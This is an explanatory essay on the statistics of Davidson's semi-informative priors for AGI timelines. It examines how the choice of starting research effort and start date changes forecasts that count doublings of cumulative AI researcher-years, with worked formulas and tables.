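# Choosing the starting effort when AGI forecasts count doublings of cumulative AI research

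## Why a count of research doublings needs a starting amount

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forecasting report from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Many forecasters of AGI ask which technical steps remain or how much computing power the job will take. Davidson deliberately leaves those questions aside. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the usual birth date of AI as a research field, and who has since received only a yearly update on the inputs to AI research and the news that AGI has not arrived. His central estimate is that in 2021 this person should give AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. Other settings he finds plausible give chances from 1% to 18%. These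 figures assume no AGI by the end of 2020.

One version of the forecast measures time by the amount of research done. The unit is the researcher-year, so ten people working for three years contribute thirty. The field's cumulative effort, R, is the total number of researcher-years spent on AI up to a given date. Each doubling of R counts as one trial, an occasion on which AGI might have appeared, and every trial has the same unknown chance of success. Before counting doublings, a forecaster has to choose a starting value for R, which cannot be zero.

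### Laplace's rule and its replacement

The model grew out of Pierre-Simon Laplace's question about what chance an observer should give to tomorrow's sunrise after seeing k sunrises in a row and knowing nothing else. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance p of success, and spread the observer's initial belief evenly over every value of p from 0 to 1. This distribution is called a prior because the observer holds it before taking the evidence into account. Updating it on k successes gives the next sunrise a chance of (k+1)/(k+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Counting gives the same number if the observer first adds two imaginary observations to the record, a virtual success and a virtual failure. Without them, the frequency would be k out of k, which would make the next sunrise certain after only three mornings.

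No one has built AGI yet, so every trial so far has failed. If each calendar year from 1956 to 2020 is a trial, there have been 64 failures, and Laplace's rule gives the next year a 1/66 chance of success. The chance that all sixteen years to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

Davidson works through this calculation to reject it. Starting with one virtual success and one virtual failure gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten, which nobody who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would have believed in 1956. The 2036 figure is also too optimistic, because under this rule the only reason for doubt is the past failures. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade drops to 83%, and with one-month trials it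 rises to 99%.

His replacement keeps the counting and gives the forecaster four inputs to set. The start date (his "regime start-time") is the date after which failures count as evidence, usually 1956 in his report. The trial definition fixes what counts as one attempt. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds, judged before any failure; it equals the virtual successes divided by all the virtual observations. The last input, the number of virtual successes, controls how fast the chance falls as failures pile up. If the first-trial probability is f and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the next trial has a chance of

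1 / (1/f + n/v).

Davidson gives an example of how v, the number of virtual successes, affects the forecast. Suppose the yearly chance of success starts at f = 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. The chance then falls to 1/150 if v = 1 and to 1/200 if v = 0.5. If v = 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which he finds far too large a change because 50 years without success was never very surprising. If v = 10, it falls only to 1/105. He favours values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

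The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and he sets it by comparing AGI with other hard research goals. For trials of one calendar year he settles on about 1/300, which yields a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. (The two numbers are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual explainer from a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives 4% as the first-trial probability itself.)

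### Why anyone counts doublings

A calendar year is a crude trial if research is what brings AGI about. The year 1957, with very few people at work, would count for as much as 2019. Davidson therefore turns to a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers at work, and δ a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make later researchers more productive; if it is negative, ideas get harder to find. Since L researchers add L researcher-years every year, L is simply the speed at which R grows, and the equation can be solved for A in terms of R. As long as φ is below 1, and leaving aside a constant of integration that will matter shortly, the solution is

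A = k · R^λ, with λ = 1/(1 − φ).

If φ < 1, a 1% rise in R raises A by a fixed percentage, whether the field is young or old. The rise is 1% when φ = 0 and about half a percent when φ = −1. There is some evidence that φ < 1. Over the twentieth century, the number of researchers in many fields grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. If φ were 1 or above, the improvement should have sped up.

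To produce a forecast, the model also needs the assumption that each 1% rise in A has the same chance of yielding AGI. Jones's equation gives no reason to assume this. Davidson grants that the assumption is not trivial, since a forecaster could just as well assign a constant chance to each absolute increase in A. He prefers percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort that AGI requires, and because successive 1% improvements seem to him to involve similar amounts of qualitative progress. Together, the two assumptions imply that every 1% rise in R has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

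Whether the trial is a 1% rise or a doubling makes no real difference. About seventy 1% rises make one doubling, so a forecaster who switches from doublings to 1% rises has seventy times as many trials and gives each a correspondingly smaller chance of success. Davidson's own calculations use rises of 0.01%. Doublings are easier to think about and to convert into years, because a field that grows at a steady rate completes the same number every year. At 11% a year, the growth rate he prefers for AI research, R doubles about every six and a half years, so the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 contain between nine and ten doublings.

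### The logarithm of zero

The number of doublings between a starting effort R₀ and a later total R is log₂(R/R₀). For example, going from 100 researcher-years to 6,400 takes six doublings. The formula causes problems only when R₀ is small, because the count grows without limit as R₀ approaches zero.

If the count begins after one researcher has worked for an hour, that researcher completes about eleven doublings in the first 2,000-hour working year, more than the whole field completed between 1956 and 2020 on the estimate above. If the count begins after one second, the same year holds almost 23. The number of doublings grows without limit as the starting amount R₀ shrinks toward zero, so if each doubling has the same nonzero chance of producing AGI, however small, AGI becomes certain. A forecaster who started the count at zero research would therefore have to believe that AGI was bound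 to arrive in the first hour of work, and even in the first second.

Davidson answers this objection in footnote 68. He writes that the model might seem to imply an "infinite probability" of AGI in the first researcher-year, though strictly the number of trials would be infinite and the probability would go to one. This would follow only if nobody had done any research before the start date of 1956. He assumes that the growth of AI technology had already reached a steady state by 1956, meaning that A was rising by a constant percentage each year. A steady state implies that "a small number of researcher-years" came before the start date. He adds that he believes analyses of this kind are standard in economics.

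Steady growth does imply earlier research. In Jones's equation, technology grows at a constant percentage rate only if the research workforce does too, and a workforce that has been growing steadily must have had researchers in earlier years, though fewer of them. Their researcher-years add up to a positive R₀. Any positive R₀ makes the count of doublings finite, so the reply does remove the absurdity of an infinite count.

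The footnote gives no figure for R₀, and calling it "small" is too vague. R₀ is in the denominator of a logarithm, so each halving of it adds one more failed trial to the record. The steady state before 1956 is also an assumption. Economists often apply the idea to whole economies that have grown for generations, and a field in its supposed founding year looks like a harder case. The forecaster still has to estimate how much work was done before 1956.

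Epoch AI gives a slightly different version of the reply, namely that AI technology did not start from a zero level. As long as A = k · R^λ holds exactly, the two versions amount to the same thing, because A is zero only when R is. They come apart once the constant of integration returns. Let the field inherit some technology A₀ from mathematics and electronics before anyone has done a day of AI research. Jones's equation then gives

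A^(1−φ) = A₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ) · δ · R.

The inherited term is equivalent to a starting effort. Dividing it by (1−φ)δ converts it to a number of researcher-years, S, and A then rises by a constant percentage for each 1% rise in R + S. So the starting amount need not be research that anyone called AI. It can represent whatever the first researchers did not have to work out for themselves, though that is harder to measure than the number of researchers.

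The same difficulty arises when Davidson defines trials by computing power, as percentage rises in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He starts the count at one dollar's worth of computation at 1956 prices and assumes that this amount could not have produced AGI. The choice is arbitrary, as he says, but it has little effect. Starting at $10 or $100 instead would raise his probability of AGI by 2036 by only about one or two percentage points, because the quantity has since grown by more than fifteen orders of magnitude. That is some fifty doublings, and a tenfold error at the start shifts the count by 3.3. The same error matters more for researcher-years, because at 11% growth it still shifts the count by 3.3 doublings, but out of fewer than ten.

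### The chance of success in the next m doublings

With one virtual success the forecast reduces to a short formula. Write β for the number of virtual failures measured in doublings, n for the doublings that have already failed, and m for the doublings still to come by the forecast date. The first doubling has a chance of 1/(β+1). After n failures the next one has a chance of 1/(β+n+1), so it fails with probability (β+n)/(β+n+1). If it does fail, the one after it fails with probability (β+n+1)/(β+n+2), and so on. The chance that all m fail is the product

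(β+n)/(β+n+1) × (β+n+1)/(β+n+2) × … × (β+n+m−1)/(β+n+m).

Every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (β+n)/(β+n+m). The chance of at least one success, and so of AGI, is

m / (β + n + m).

The formula holds for any kind of trial, so we can check it against the calendar-year figures. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means β = 299. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next 16 is 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's table. He also points out that β is the median number of trials before success, as seen from the start date, because the formula gives one half when n is zero and m is β.

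Suppose the first doubling has a 5% chance of producing AGI, so β = 19. The count starts at 100 researcher-years of cumulative research and has now reached 6,400, which gives n = 6. The forecaster expects 25,600 by the forecast date, so m = 2. The chance that both of these doublings fail is 25/26 × 26/27 = 25/27, and the chance of AGI is 2/27, or 7.4%.

The starting effort, R₀, affects only n, the number of doublings that have already failed. The number of doublings to come, m, depends on the present and future totals. Keeping β at 19 and changing only R₀ gives the following results.

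| Starting effort (R₀) | Failed doublings up to 6,400 researcher-years (n) | Chance, seen from the start, of AGI by that point | Chance of AGI in the next two doublings, after those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researcher-years | 6 | 24% | 7.4% |
| 1 researcher-year | 12.6 | 40% | 5.9% |
| 1 hour | 23.6 | 55% | 4.5% |
| 1 second | 35.4 | 65% | 3.5% |
| None | unlimited | 100% | 0% |

As the last row shows, a forecast with no starting effort implies that AGI was certain to have happened already. Since it has not happened, the forecast gives no chance that any amount of further research will produce it. Setting R₀ too low is a milder version of the same mistake. It overstates the chance that past research would have produced AGI and understates the chance that future research will.

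The forecast changes slowly with the starting effort, though. Cutting the starting effort from 100 researcher-years to one second of work, a factor of 720 million, roughly halves the forecast. The logarithm that causes the trouble at zero also reduces the effect of errors in the starting effort elsewhere. Because β and n appear only as a sum, halving the starting effort has exactly the same effect on the forecast as adding one virtual failure to the prior. A forecaster can therefore compensate for a doubtful R₀, deliberately or not, by choosing a different β.

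Davidson accepts that a constant chance of success per trial is unrealistic, since researchers would build AGI in stages. But he argues that the formula also works without assuming trials, as a direct statement of belief about how much effort AGI will take. R₀ is then the lower end of the forecaster's range of possible answers, and it still cannot be zero.

### Counting single researcher-years

A forecaster can easily avoid the logarithm by counting each researcher-year as one trial. The count then stays finite even if it starts from zero research, and leaving out a few early researchers would remove only a few trials among many thousands.

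Davidson rejects this option mainly because it makes the forecast too narrow. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AGI will arrive within a million researcher-years. With one virtual success, the chance that it arrives within R researcher-years is R/(1,000,000 + R), which is 9% at a hundred thousand, 50% at a million and 91% at ten million. More than four-fifths of the probability therefore lies within two orders of magnitude, which is too narrow a range for someone who has no idea whether AGI needs ten thousand researcher-years or ten billion. Davidson also estimates that when research grows exponentially, most of the probability falls within about twenty years. At 11% annual growth, research takes about 21 years to pass through the middle half of the probability, from a third of a million researcher-years to three million.

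His other reason is diminishing returns. Economists who study innovation, including Nicholas Bloom, find that a given amount of research tends to produce less progress as time goes on. Giving every researcher-year the same chance of success leaves this out, because the millionth is then as likely to succeed as the hundredth. The percentage count accounts for it, since doubling a total that is ten times as large takes ten times as much work.

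There is a case for counting single researcher-years instead. A growing field then makes more attempts at AGI each year, and Davidson allows that this may make it reasonable to think AGI likelier in 2030 than in 1960. He looked at two researcher-year definitions with this property and favours neither. The percentage count can also put too much probability on very large amounts of research. In the invented case above, with 100 researcher-years at the start and β = 19, the chance of AGI reaches a quarter at about 8,000 researcher-years and a half at 52 million. It does not reach three-quarters until the field has completed 57 doublings, which is more work than eight billion people could do in a billion years. In practice, the last quarter of the probability goes to AGI never arriving. Davidson counts the long tail as a strength, since AGI may take a very long time. Someone who finds it excessive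 could put an upper limit on the effort required, but Davidson warns that his kind of prior is a poor fit for anyone with a definite end-point in mind.

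## Choosing the date from which failures count

Before estimating the starting effort, a forecaster has to choose when to start counting failures. Davidson asks for a date such that failing to build AGI before it "tells us very little" about the chance of success after it.

A failure is informative only if some of the forecaster's hypotheses made it less likely than others did. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thinks AGI may take thirty years of serious research, or three hundred. Both hypotheses imply that there was no AGI in 1930, when nobody had a digital computer, so its absence then gives no reason to prefer either one. The absence of AGI in 1990 does favor the three-hundred-year hypothesis, because the thirty-year hypothesis implied that AGI would exist by then.

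Taken literally, the criterion excludes only dates that are too late. For example, 5000 BC meets it, because we learn nothing about AGI from its absence before then. Very early dates are still a poor choice, because the model gives every trial after the start date the same chance of success, and a year in ancient Mesopotamia did not have the same chance as 1990. So a forecaster needs the latest date that meets the criterion.

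### Five dates in the calendar-year count

Davidson usually counts failures from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and compares that date with four others. Two of them are 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. He has an imagined objector argue for 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work and AGI would automate all of it. The latest date is 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy machines capable of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, which he treats as comparable to the computing power of a human brain.

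The table gives his probability of AGI by the end of 2036 for each start date, counting one trial per calendar year and assuming no AGI by the end of 2020.

| First-trial probability | 5000 BC | 1650 | 1945 | 1956 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.23% | 3.7% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 0.22% | 3.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 0.22% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 0.20% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

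The formula m/(β + n + m) explains the pattern. The forecast covers the next sixteen years, so m is 16, and the start date changes only n, the number of failed years. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, β is 99. Starting in 1956 gives 64 failures and a denominator of 179, while starting in 2000 gives 20 failures and a denominator of 135, so the later date raises the forecast by about a third. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, β is 999, and the same change of date lowers the denominator from 1,079 to 1,035, which hardly changes the forecast. Starting in 1650 raises the denominator only to 1,385. Someone who expected AGI to take about a thousand years would not be very surprised by 370 years without it.

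If failures count from 5000 BC, there are about 7,000 of them, so the forecast is close to 16/7,000 whether the forecaster began as an optimist or a sceptic.

A forecaster who ignored every failure up to 2020 would get the highest forecast that the choice of start date allows, which is 16/115, or 14%, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, and 1.6% with 1/1000. A later start date can therefore raise a forecast a good deal only if the first-trial probability is fairly high. Under Laplace's rule, the extreme case, moving the date from 1800 to 2000 raises the forecast from 7% to 43%.

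### How many trials happened before 1956

The column for 5000 BC counts a year of early farming the same as a year at a modern university. Davidson thinks this makes the negative update far too strong, because technology advances much faster now than it did in antiquity. He instead gives each year a weight and adds up the weights. He scales them so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial. A year with a tenth of that average weight then counts as a tenth of a trial.

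He tries three weights. The first is world population, which is the easiest to estimate. He reasons that twice as many people should make twice as much technological progress. The second is the growth rate of the world economy, which is closer to what he wants to measure but harder to know for ancient times. The third is technological progress in the leading countries, which is closer still. He uses the growth of French output per person for this, because France has usable data and was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times. These estimates are the least certain of the three.

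| First-trial probability | No trials before 1956 | French output per person (139 trials) | Population (168 trials) | World economic growth (220 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 7.3% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

This adjustment reduces seven thousand years to between 139 and 220 trials. The forecast for 2036 is then between 1% and 7% regardless of the first-trial probability, and Davidson concludes that anyone who takes very early dates seriously should avoid the top of his range.

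The repair also shows that choosing an early date is equivalent to lowering the first-trial probability in 1956, because only the sum of β and n enters the formula. A forecaster who starts in 5000 BC at 1/100 and then counts 139 failures has the same beliefs in 1956 as one who starts in 1956 at 1/239. Davidson therefore suggests, as a shortcut, keeping the date at 1956 and lowering the first-trial probability somewhat. His central value of 1/300 in 1956 is equivalent to starting in 5000 BC at about 1/161.

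Even 139 trials is probably too many. All three weights measure general technological progress, which could not have produced AGI without computers under either the thirty-year or the three-hundred-year hypothesis. By Davidson's criterion, the centuries before computers therefore provide almost no evidence. The weighted figures are better read as a limit on how much an early start date can distort a forecast.

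### The same dates in a count of doublings

When the trials are doublings of cumulative research, the start date affects the forecast only by determining how much research effort the field had accumulated by then. Two forecasters who choose different dates but assume the same starting effort get the same forecast.

Davidson's researcher-year forecasts assume that total researcher-years grow at a constant rate from the start date to 2036. In his central case the rate is 11% a year, and his inputs imply a β of about 18 doublings, converted from the calendar-year value of 1/300. His high case has 16% growth and a β of about 6, converted from 1/100. The 1956 and 2000 forecasts below are his. The 1945 and 2012 forecasts apply the same growth rates to those start dates.

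| Start date | Failed doublings, central case | Chance of AGI by 2036, central case | Failed doublings, high case | Chance of AGI by 2036, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 11.3 | 7.6% | 16.1 | 13% |
| 1956 | 9.6 | 8% | 13.7 | 15% |
| 2000 | 3.0 | 10% | 4.3 | 25% |
| 2012 | 1.2 | 11% | 1.7 | 31% |

Moving the start from 1956 back to 1945 adds fewer than two failed doublings to the central count and lowers the forecast by less than half a percentage point. This assumes that research also grew at 11% a year between 1945 and 1956, but the actual rate is unknown. If the total instead grew a hundredfold over those years, the earlier start would add 6.6 doublings and lower the central forecast to 6.5%.

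Davidson gives a different reason for ignoring very early dates here. He writes that there were no AI researchers or digital computers before 1940, so very few trials took place in each of those years. The argument works if the total includes older research that was growing slowly, such as work in mathematics and electronics. The count cannot start in 1939 if the total was zero then.

A late start date matters more here than in the calendar-year count, especially in the high case, where the forecast rises from 15% to 25%. This is because AI research grew so quickly. Davidson takes 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, as the normal growth of a research field. At 16% a year, the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 contain as many doublings as about 226 years of normal growth. An optimist who expected even odds of AGI within 99 normal years has to lower the forecast sharply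 after 226 years' worth of failure. Starting in 2000 leaves only about 70 years' worth, so most of that reduction disappears.

If failures count only from 2000, the starting effort still includes all research done before then, and the forecaster ignores only the earlier failures. The starting effort is also easier to estimate for 2000 than for 1956 because the records are better. That is not a reason to choose 2000, though, because the criterion is what we can learn from the failures.

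### Whether AI was a serious field in 1956

In a footnote, Davidson raises the objection that AI in 1956 was not a serious science on a par with physics or chemistry, but a new branch of computer science that might have been a passing fad. The objection could undermine his first-trial probability as well as the choice of date. He bases that probability mainly on a comparison with ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields have set out to build, and a person in 1956 could not have known that AI belonged in that group. If the comparison relies on what AI later became, the forecast for 1956 contains hindsight.

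A forecaster who accepts the objection can start the count later. The field was clearly established by 1975, by which time the AI researchers Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had all won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, first given only in 1966. Starting in 1975 raises the calendar-year forecast from 8.9% to 10% with a first-trial probability of 1/100, and from 4.2% to 4.4% with 1/300. Moving the start date to meet the objection therefore changes the calendar-year forecast only slightly.

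An early start date does more harm to a count of doublings. At a steady 11% growth rate, starting in 1975 removes about three of the ten failed doublings and raises the central forecast from 8% to nearly 9%. New fields usually grow faster than that at first, and if AI did too, the nineteen years before 1975 contain more doublings. The years when AI research was least serious may therefore account for a large share of the failures.

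Davidson also allows for a delay on the grounds that AGI would have to be built in stages. A forecaster who thinks the field had no chance of success in its first ten years can start in 1966. Davidson does not find this fully satisfactory, because the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero to its full value in a single year.

A reader who commented on Epoch AI's explainer denies that there is any clear-cut "first trial". The reader is right, since nobody can say exactly when people began trying to build AGI. This uncertainty matters little if each trial is a calendar year, because placing the first trial anywhere between 1950 and 1960 changes n by at most ten, in a denominator of about 380. It matters more when counting doublings, because cumulative research was smallest in those early years and could double fastest. Moving the start by a few years could change n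 by as much as the whole period since 2000 does.

### Choosing a late date after seeing the failures

The argument for starting in 2000 depends on hardware. If AGI needs about as much computing power as a brain, nobody could have built it in 1970 however good their ideas were, so the failures of 1970 are not evidence of how hard the ideas are. On this argument, those failures don't rule out the thirty-year hypothesis, because the thirty years could not begin until computers were powerful enough.

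Forecasters who propose counting from 2000 already know that nobody succeeded before then. A forecaster who moves the date forward each time the field disappoints never has to lower the forecast, and in 2050 might argue for counting from 2040. Someone who started in 1956 at 1/100 a year and counted every failure would be down to 1/144 by 2000. Restarting the count in 2000 at 1/100 discards that evidence. The effect is larger in the high researcher-year case, where the chance of success in the next doubling would have fallen from about 14% to 6% by 2000, and the new date restores it to 14%.

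Starting the count in 2000 also relies on two kinds of evidence that Davidson wanted to keep from his isolated observer: estimates of the computation that AGI requires, and comparisons between AI systems and the brain. When he uses brain-based estimates elsewhere, he grants that they depart somewhat from the spirit of the exercise.

The hardware argument may still be right, and a forecaster who is unsure of it can give it a weight and let the failures adjust that weight. Davidson recommends combining models this way, with each model gaining or losing weight according to the probability it gave to no AGI by 2020. Suppose a forecaster in the high researcher-year case gives equal weight to starting in 1956 and starting in 2000. The 1956 start gave a 30% chance of no AGI by 2020, and the 2000 start gave 58%. The failures therefore raise the weight on the 2000 start from 50% to 66%, and the combined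 forecast for 2036 is about 21%. If the 2000 start had begun with only 10% of the weight, it would end with 18%, and the forecast would be about 17%.

The failures give some support to the late date, so a forecaster who finds it more plausible after seeing them is not simply cheating. But they don't justify giving it all the weight. The starting weight has to reflect how convincing the hardware argument was before anyone looked at the results, which is hard to judge honestly afterwards. A late date also leaves a model with few failures that could count against it. Davidson compares a researcher-year model with very fast growth, 21% a year, to his calendar-year model, giving each half the weight at the start. By 2020, the fast-growth model's weight falls to 38% if its count begins in 1956, but only to 48% if it begins in 2000.

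He gives late dates zero weight in his low estimate, 15% in his central one and 80% in his high one.

### A start around 2012

Someone persuaded to count failures from 2000 might prefer a later date, such as 2012. That year, a neural network trained on graphics processors won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, soon became the dominant approach to AI. If AGI will come from deep learning, one could argue that the failures of earlier methods are weak evidence about its prospects.

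To meet the start-date criterion, the argument for starting in 2012 has to show that no earlier approach could have succeeded, and that a forecaster should have thought so before those approaches failed. The second condition is harder to meet, because much of the early field hoped to build intelligence from logic and symbols. That approach accounted for a real part of the chance that AGI would come quickly, so its failure is a reason to think the problem is harder. A 2012 start date ignores this evidence. The argument also depends on knowing which methods worked, information that Davidson's isolated observer does not have.

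The case for a late start is stronger if it rests on computing power. Davidson's "brain debugging" hypothesis says that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a human brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find its faults, which takes about 10²¹ operations. On this hypothesis, failures count only once someone has used that much computation to develop a single system. That happened not long before 2020, the year OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 300 times as much. Davidson applies the hypothesis to a forecast that treats increases in computing power as trials and assumes an even chance of AGI by the time one system has used as much computation as the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors. In that forecast, the late start raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from about 12% to about 17%. He calls the biological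 hypotheses highly speculative and says that he does not literally believe any of them.

For research effort, moving the start from 2000 to 2012 matters much less than moving it from 1956 to 2000. The central forecast rises from 10% to 11%, and would reach only 12% if no failures were counted. The high forecast rises more, from 25% to 31%, and would reach 36% if no failures were counted.

These figures assume that the research total includes everything done before 2012. A forecaster who thinks the older work was irrelevant to deep learning should also leave it out of the total, which changes the forecast again. Suppose, for illustration, that cumulative deep-learning research grew a hundredfold between 2012 and 2020. Those eight years would then contain 6.6 failed doublings, compared with 1.2 in the steady-growth count. With the central β and the same 2.4 doublings still to come, the chance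 of AGI by 2036 would be about 9%, within a percentage point of the forecast that starts in 1956.

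## Estimating the research already done at the start

A forecaster who starts the count in 1956, because we learn so little about AGI from earlier failures, still has to estimate how much AI research had been done by that January. The term "artificial intelligence" was only a few months old, and nobody had recorded the amount of research or counted the people doing it. Depending on the method, estimates of this starting effort, R₀, range from one researcher-year to ten thousand.

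To compare the methods, suppose that ten researchers were at work at the start of 1956 and that their number has grown by 11% a year ever since. Ten is the figure Davidson assumes when he turns later headcounts into growth rates, and 11% is the rate he prefers. After t years the cumulative effort is

R(t) = R₀ + 95.8 × (1.11^t − 1).

The 95.8 is ten researchers divided by the natural logarithm of 1.11, which converts 11% growth to a continuous rate of 10.4%. These researchers add about 76,000 researcher-years to R₀ by 2020 and about 405,000 by 2036. The table shows the number of doublings for four values of R₀.

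| Starting effort (R₀) | Time taken by the first doubling | Doublings in the first year | Doublings in the first decade | Doublings, 1956 to 2020 | Doublings, 2020 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher-year | 5 weeks | 3.5 | 7.5 | 16.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 researcher-years | 11 months | 1.0 | 4.2 | 12.9 | 2.4 |
| 96 researcher-years | 6.6 years | 0.15 | 1.5 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 researcher-years | 23 years | 0.015 | 0.23 | 6.3 | 2.4 |

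The last column barely changes because even 1,000 researcher-years is only about 1% of the total by 2020. The number of failed doublings differs mostly because of the first few years. Between 1966 and 2020, the field completes 8.7 doublings whether it began with one researcher-year or ten.

### One researcher-year by convention

The easiest choice is to set R₀ to one researcher-year. This requires no estimate of past research, and all forecasters who adopt it will use the same starting value. A programmer who adds 1 to the total before taking its logarithm, a common way to avoid the logarithm of zero, makes the same choice, perhaps without noticing.

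They agree only because they use the same unit, one researcher-year, which is an arbitrary choice. Starting from one researcher-month instead would add 3.6 doublings to the count of past doublings, and starting from one researcher-decade would remove 3.3.

The convention of starting from one researcher-year also gives odd results for the early field. Ten people complete a researcher-year in about five weeks, so the first doubling is over by early February 1956. By the end of December there have been 3.5 doublings, more than the 2.4 between 2020 and 2036, when the field does some 329,000 researcher-years of work. Almost half of the failures counted up to 2020 come from the first decade. One researcher-year is too low a starting figure because the founders had substantial earlier work to build on.

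### The founders and their years

A more historical method is to list the people working on AI by 1956 and add up the years they had spent on it. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop was for ten men to work for two months, which is about 1.7 researcher-years. A forecaster who counted only the workshop would therefore get a figure close to the one-year convention.

But the participants and their predecessors had already been working for years. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of neurons in 1943. Alan Turing wrote about thinking machines and Claude Shannon about chess-playing machines in 1950. Arthur Samuel was programming a computer to play checkers at IBM in the early 1950s, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic by the time of the workshop. Ten people working for five years come to 50 researcher-years,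 and ten people working since 1943 come to 130, a difference of 1.4 doublings.

This method relies on names and dates that anyone can check, but it is hard to decide how much of each person's time to count. Shannon spent most of those years on information theory, and McCulloch was a psychiatrist and physiologist, so counting all of their time would make the estimate too high. A list compiled from histories of the field will also leave out lesser-known people who did some of the work, which makes the estimate too low. I see no way to tell which error is larger.

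### Dividing the headcount by its growth rate

If the number of researchers has been growing at a constant rate g for a long time, nobody has to list them year by year. This year's L researchers follow L/(1+g) last year, L/(1+g)² the year before, and so on back. The sum of this series is close to

R₀ = L/g.

With L = 10 and g = 11%, the formula gives 91 researcher-years. Allowing for growth within each year gives 96, the figure in the table. Dividing by the growth rate therefore amounts to assuming that all ten founders had been working for 9.6 years, since the middle of 1946. This agrees fairly well with the founders' list.

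Davidson uses this method but never states a value for R₀. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy report, he assumes that the number of researchers and the cumulative total of researcher-years grow at the same rate at the start date. The total, R, rises each year by that year's headcount, L, so its growth rate is L/R. Setting L/R equal to g, the growth rate of the headcount, gives R = L/g. He does the equivalent in calculus in the appendix that derives his trial definition, where the integral for cumulative research starts in the infinitely distant past.

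Under this assumption, the number of founders doesn't affect the number of doublings. Ten founders imply R₀ = 96 and a thousand imply R₀ = 9,600, but the total in 2020 is also a hundred times as large in the second case, so 64 years of 11% growth contain 9.6 doublings in both. He can therefore forecast with researcher-years without knowing how many researchers there were in 1956, which is a strong reason for a forecaster who knows little about the period to use his method.

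With ten researchers in 1956 and steady 11% growth, the formula implies about three in 1945, one in 1934, and a fraction of a person in every earlier year. Davidson puts the number of AI researchers before 1940 at zero, but the formula places 18 of the 96 researcher-years before that date. Removing them leaves 78 and adds only 0.3 of a doubling to the record, so the contradiction makes little difference.

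The growth rate is a bigger worry, because the g in the formula should be the rate before 1956, whereas the 11% comes from recent data. A field may grow much faster in its first years. Suppose the number of researchers had been rising by 50% a year up to 1956. The ten founders would then have only about 25 researcher-years behind them, which adds nearly two failed doublings. The cumulative total would also have grown faster than the headcount for a while after 1956, at about 40% a year at first and slowing towards 11% only later, which the steady-state assumption rules out.

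### Credit for work in neighbouring fields

The founders also inherited ideas and machines from people who would not have called themselves AI researchers. They used mathematical logic, Turing's theory of computation, the statistics of decision-making, and Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Most importantly, they had digital computers. In Jones's equation, inherited technology is equivalent to a starting amount of research, so leaving it out makes R₀ too low.

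It is hard to decide how much of the work in these fields to count as AI research. Suppose 500 people had worked in the relevant parts of them for twenty years, and a tenth of their work was useful for AI. That gives 1,000 researcher-years, the bottom row of the table. The credit would be 100 researcher-years if a hundredth of the work was useful and 10,000 if all of it was, a difference of 6.6 doublings. The figure of 500 people is also invented, and the period would be longer than twenty years if it started with George Boole's algebra of logic in the 1850s.

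A forecaster who credits work in neighbouring fields before 1956 should also credit it afterwards, because AI has continued to draw on statistics, electronics and neuroscience. Suppose these fields had contributed 10,000 useful researcher-years by 1956, and that this total then grew at 4.3% a year, the rate for American research as a whole. The combined total would double 4.5 times by 2020 and another 1.6 times by 2036. If the forecaster stops crediting these fields in 1956, the figures are 3.1 and 2.3. Compared with giving no credit at all, crediting them throughout lowers both the number of past doublings that failed to produce AGI and the number to come, which therefore no longer stays at the table's constant 2.4. With a credit of only 1,000 researcher-years, continuing the credit after 1956 makes little difference, giving 6.4 past doublings instead of 6.1, and 2.3 to come.

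I would not rely on any single number from this method. It is more useful for showing that 96 researcher-years is probably a low estimate of the research the founders had to work with.

### The smallest effort that could have succeeded

The methods so far estimate how much research people had done. A forecaster can instead estimate the least research AGI could take, and start the count when the field's total reaches that amount. R₀ then reflects the forecaster's beliefs about AGI, which matches the reading of the model in which R₀ is the lower end of the range of research AGI might require.

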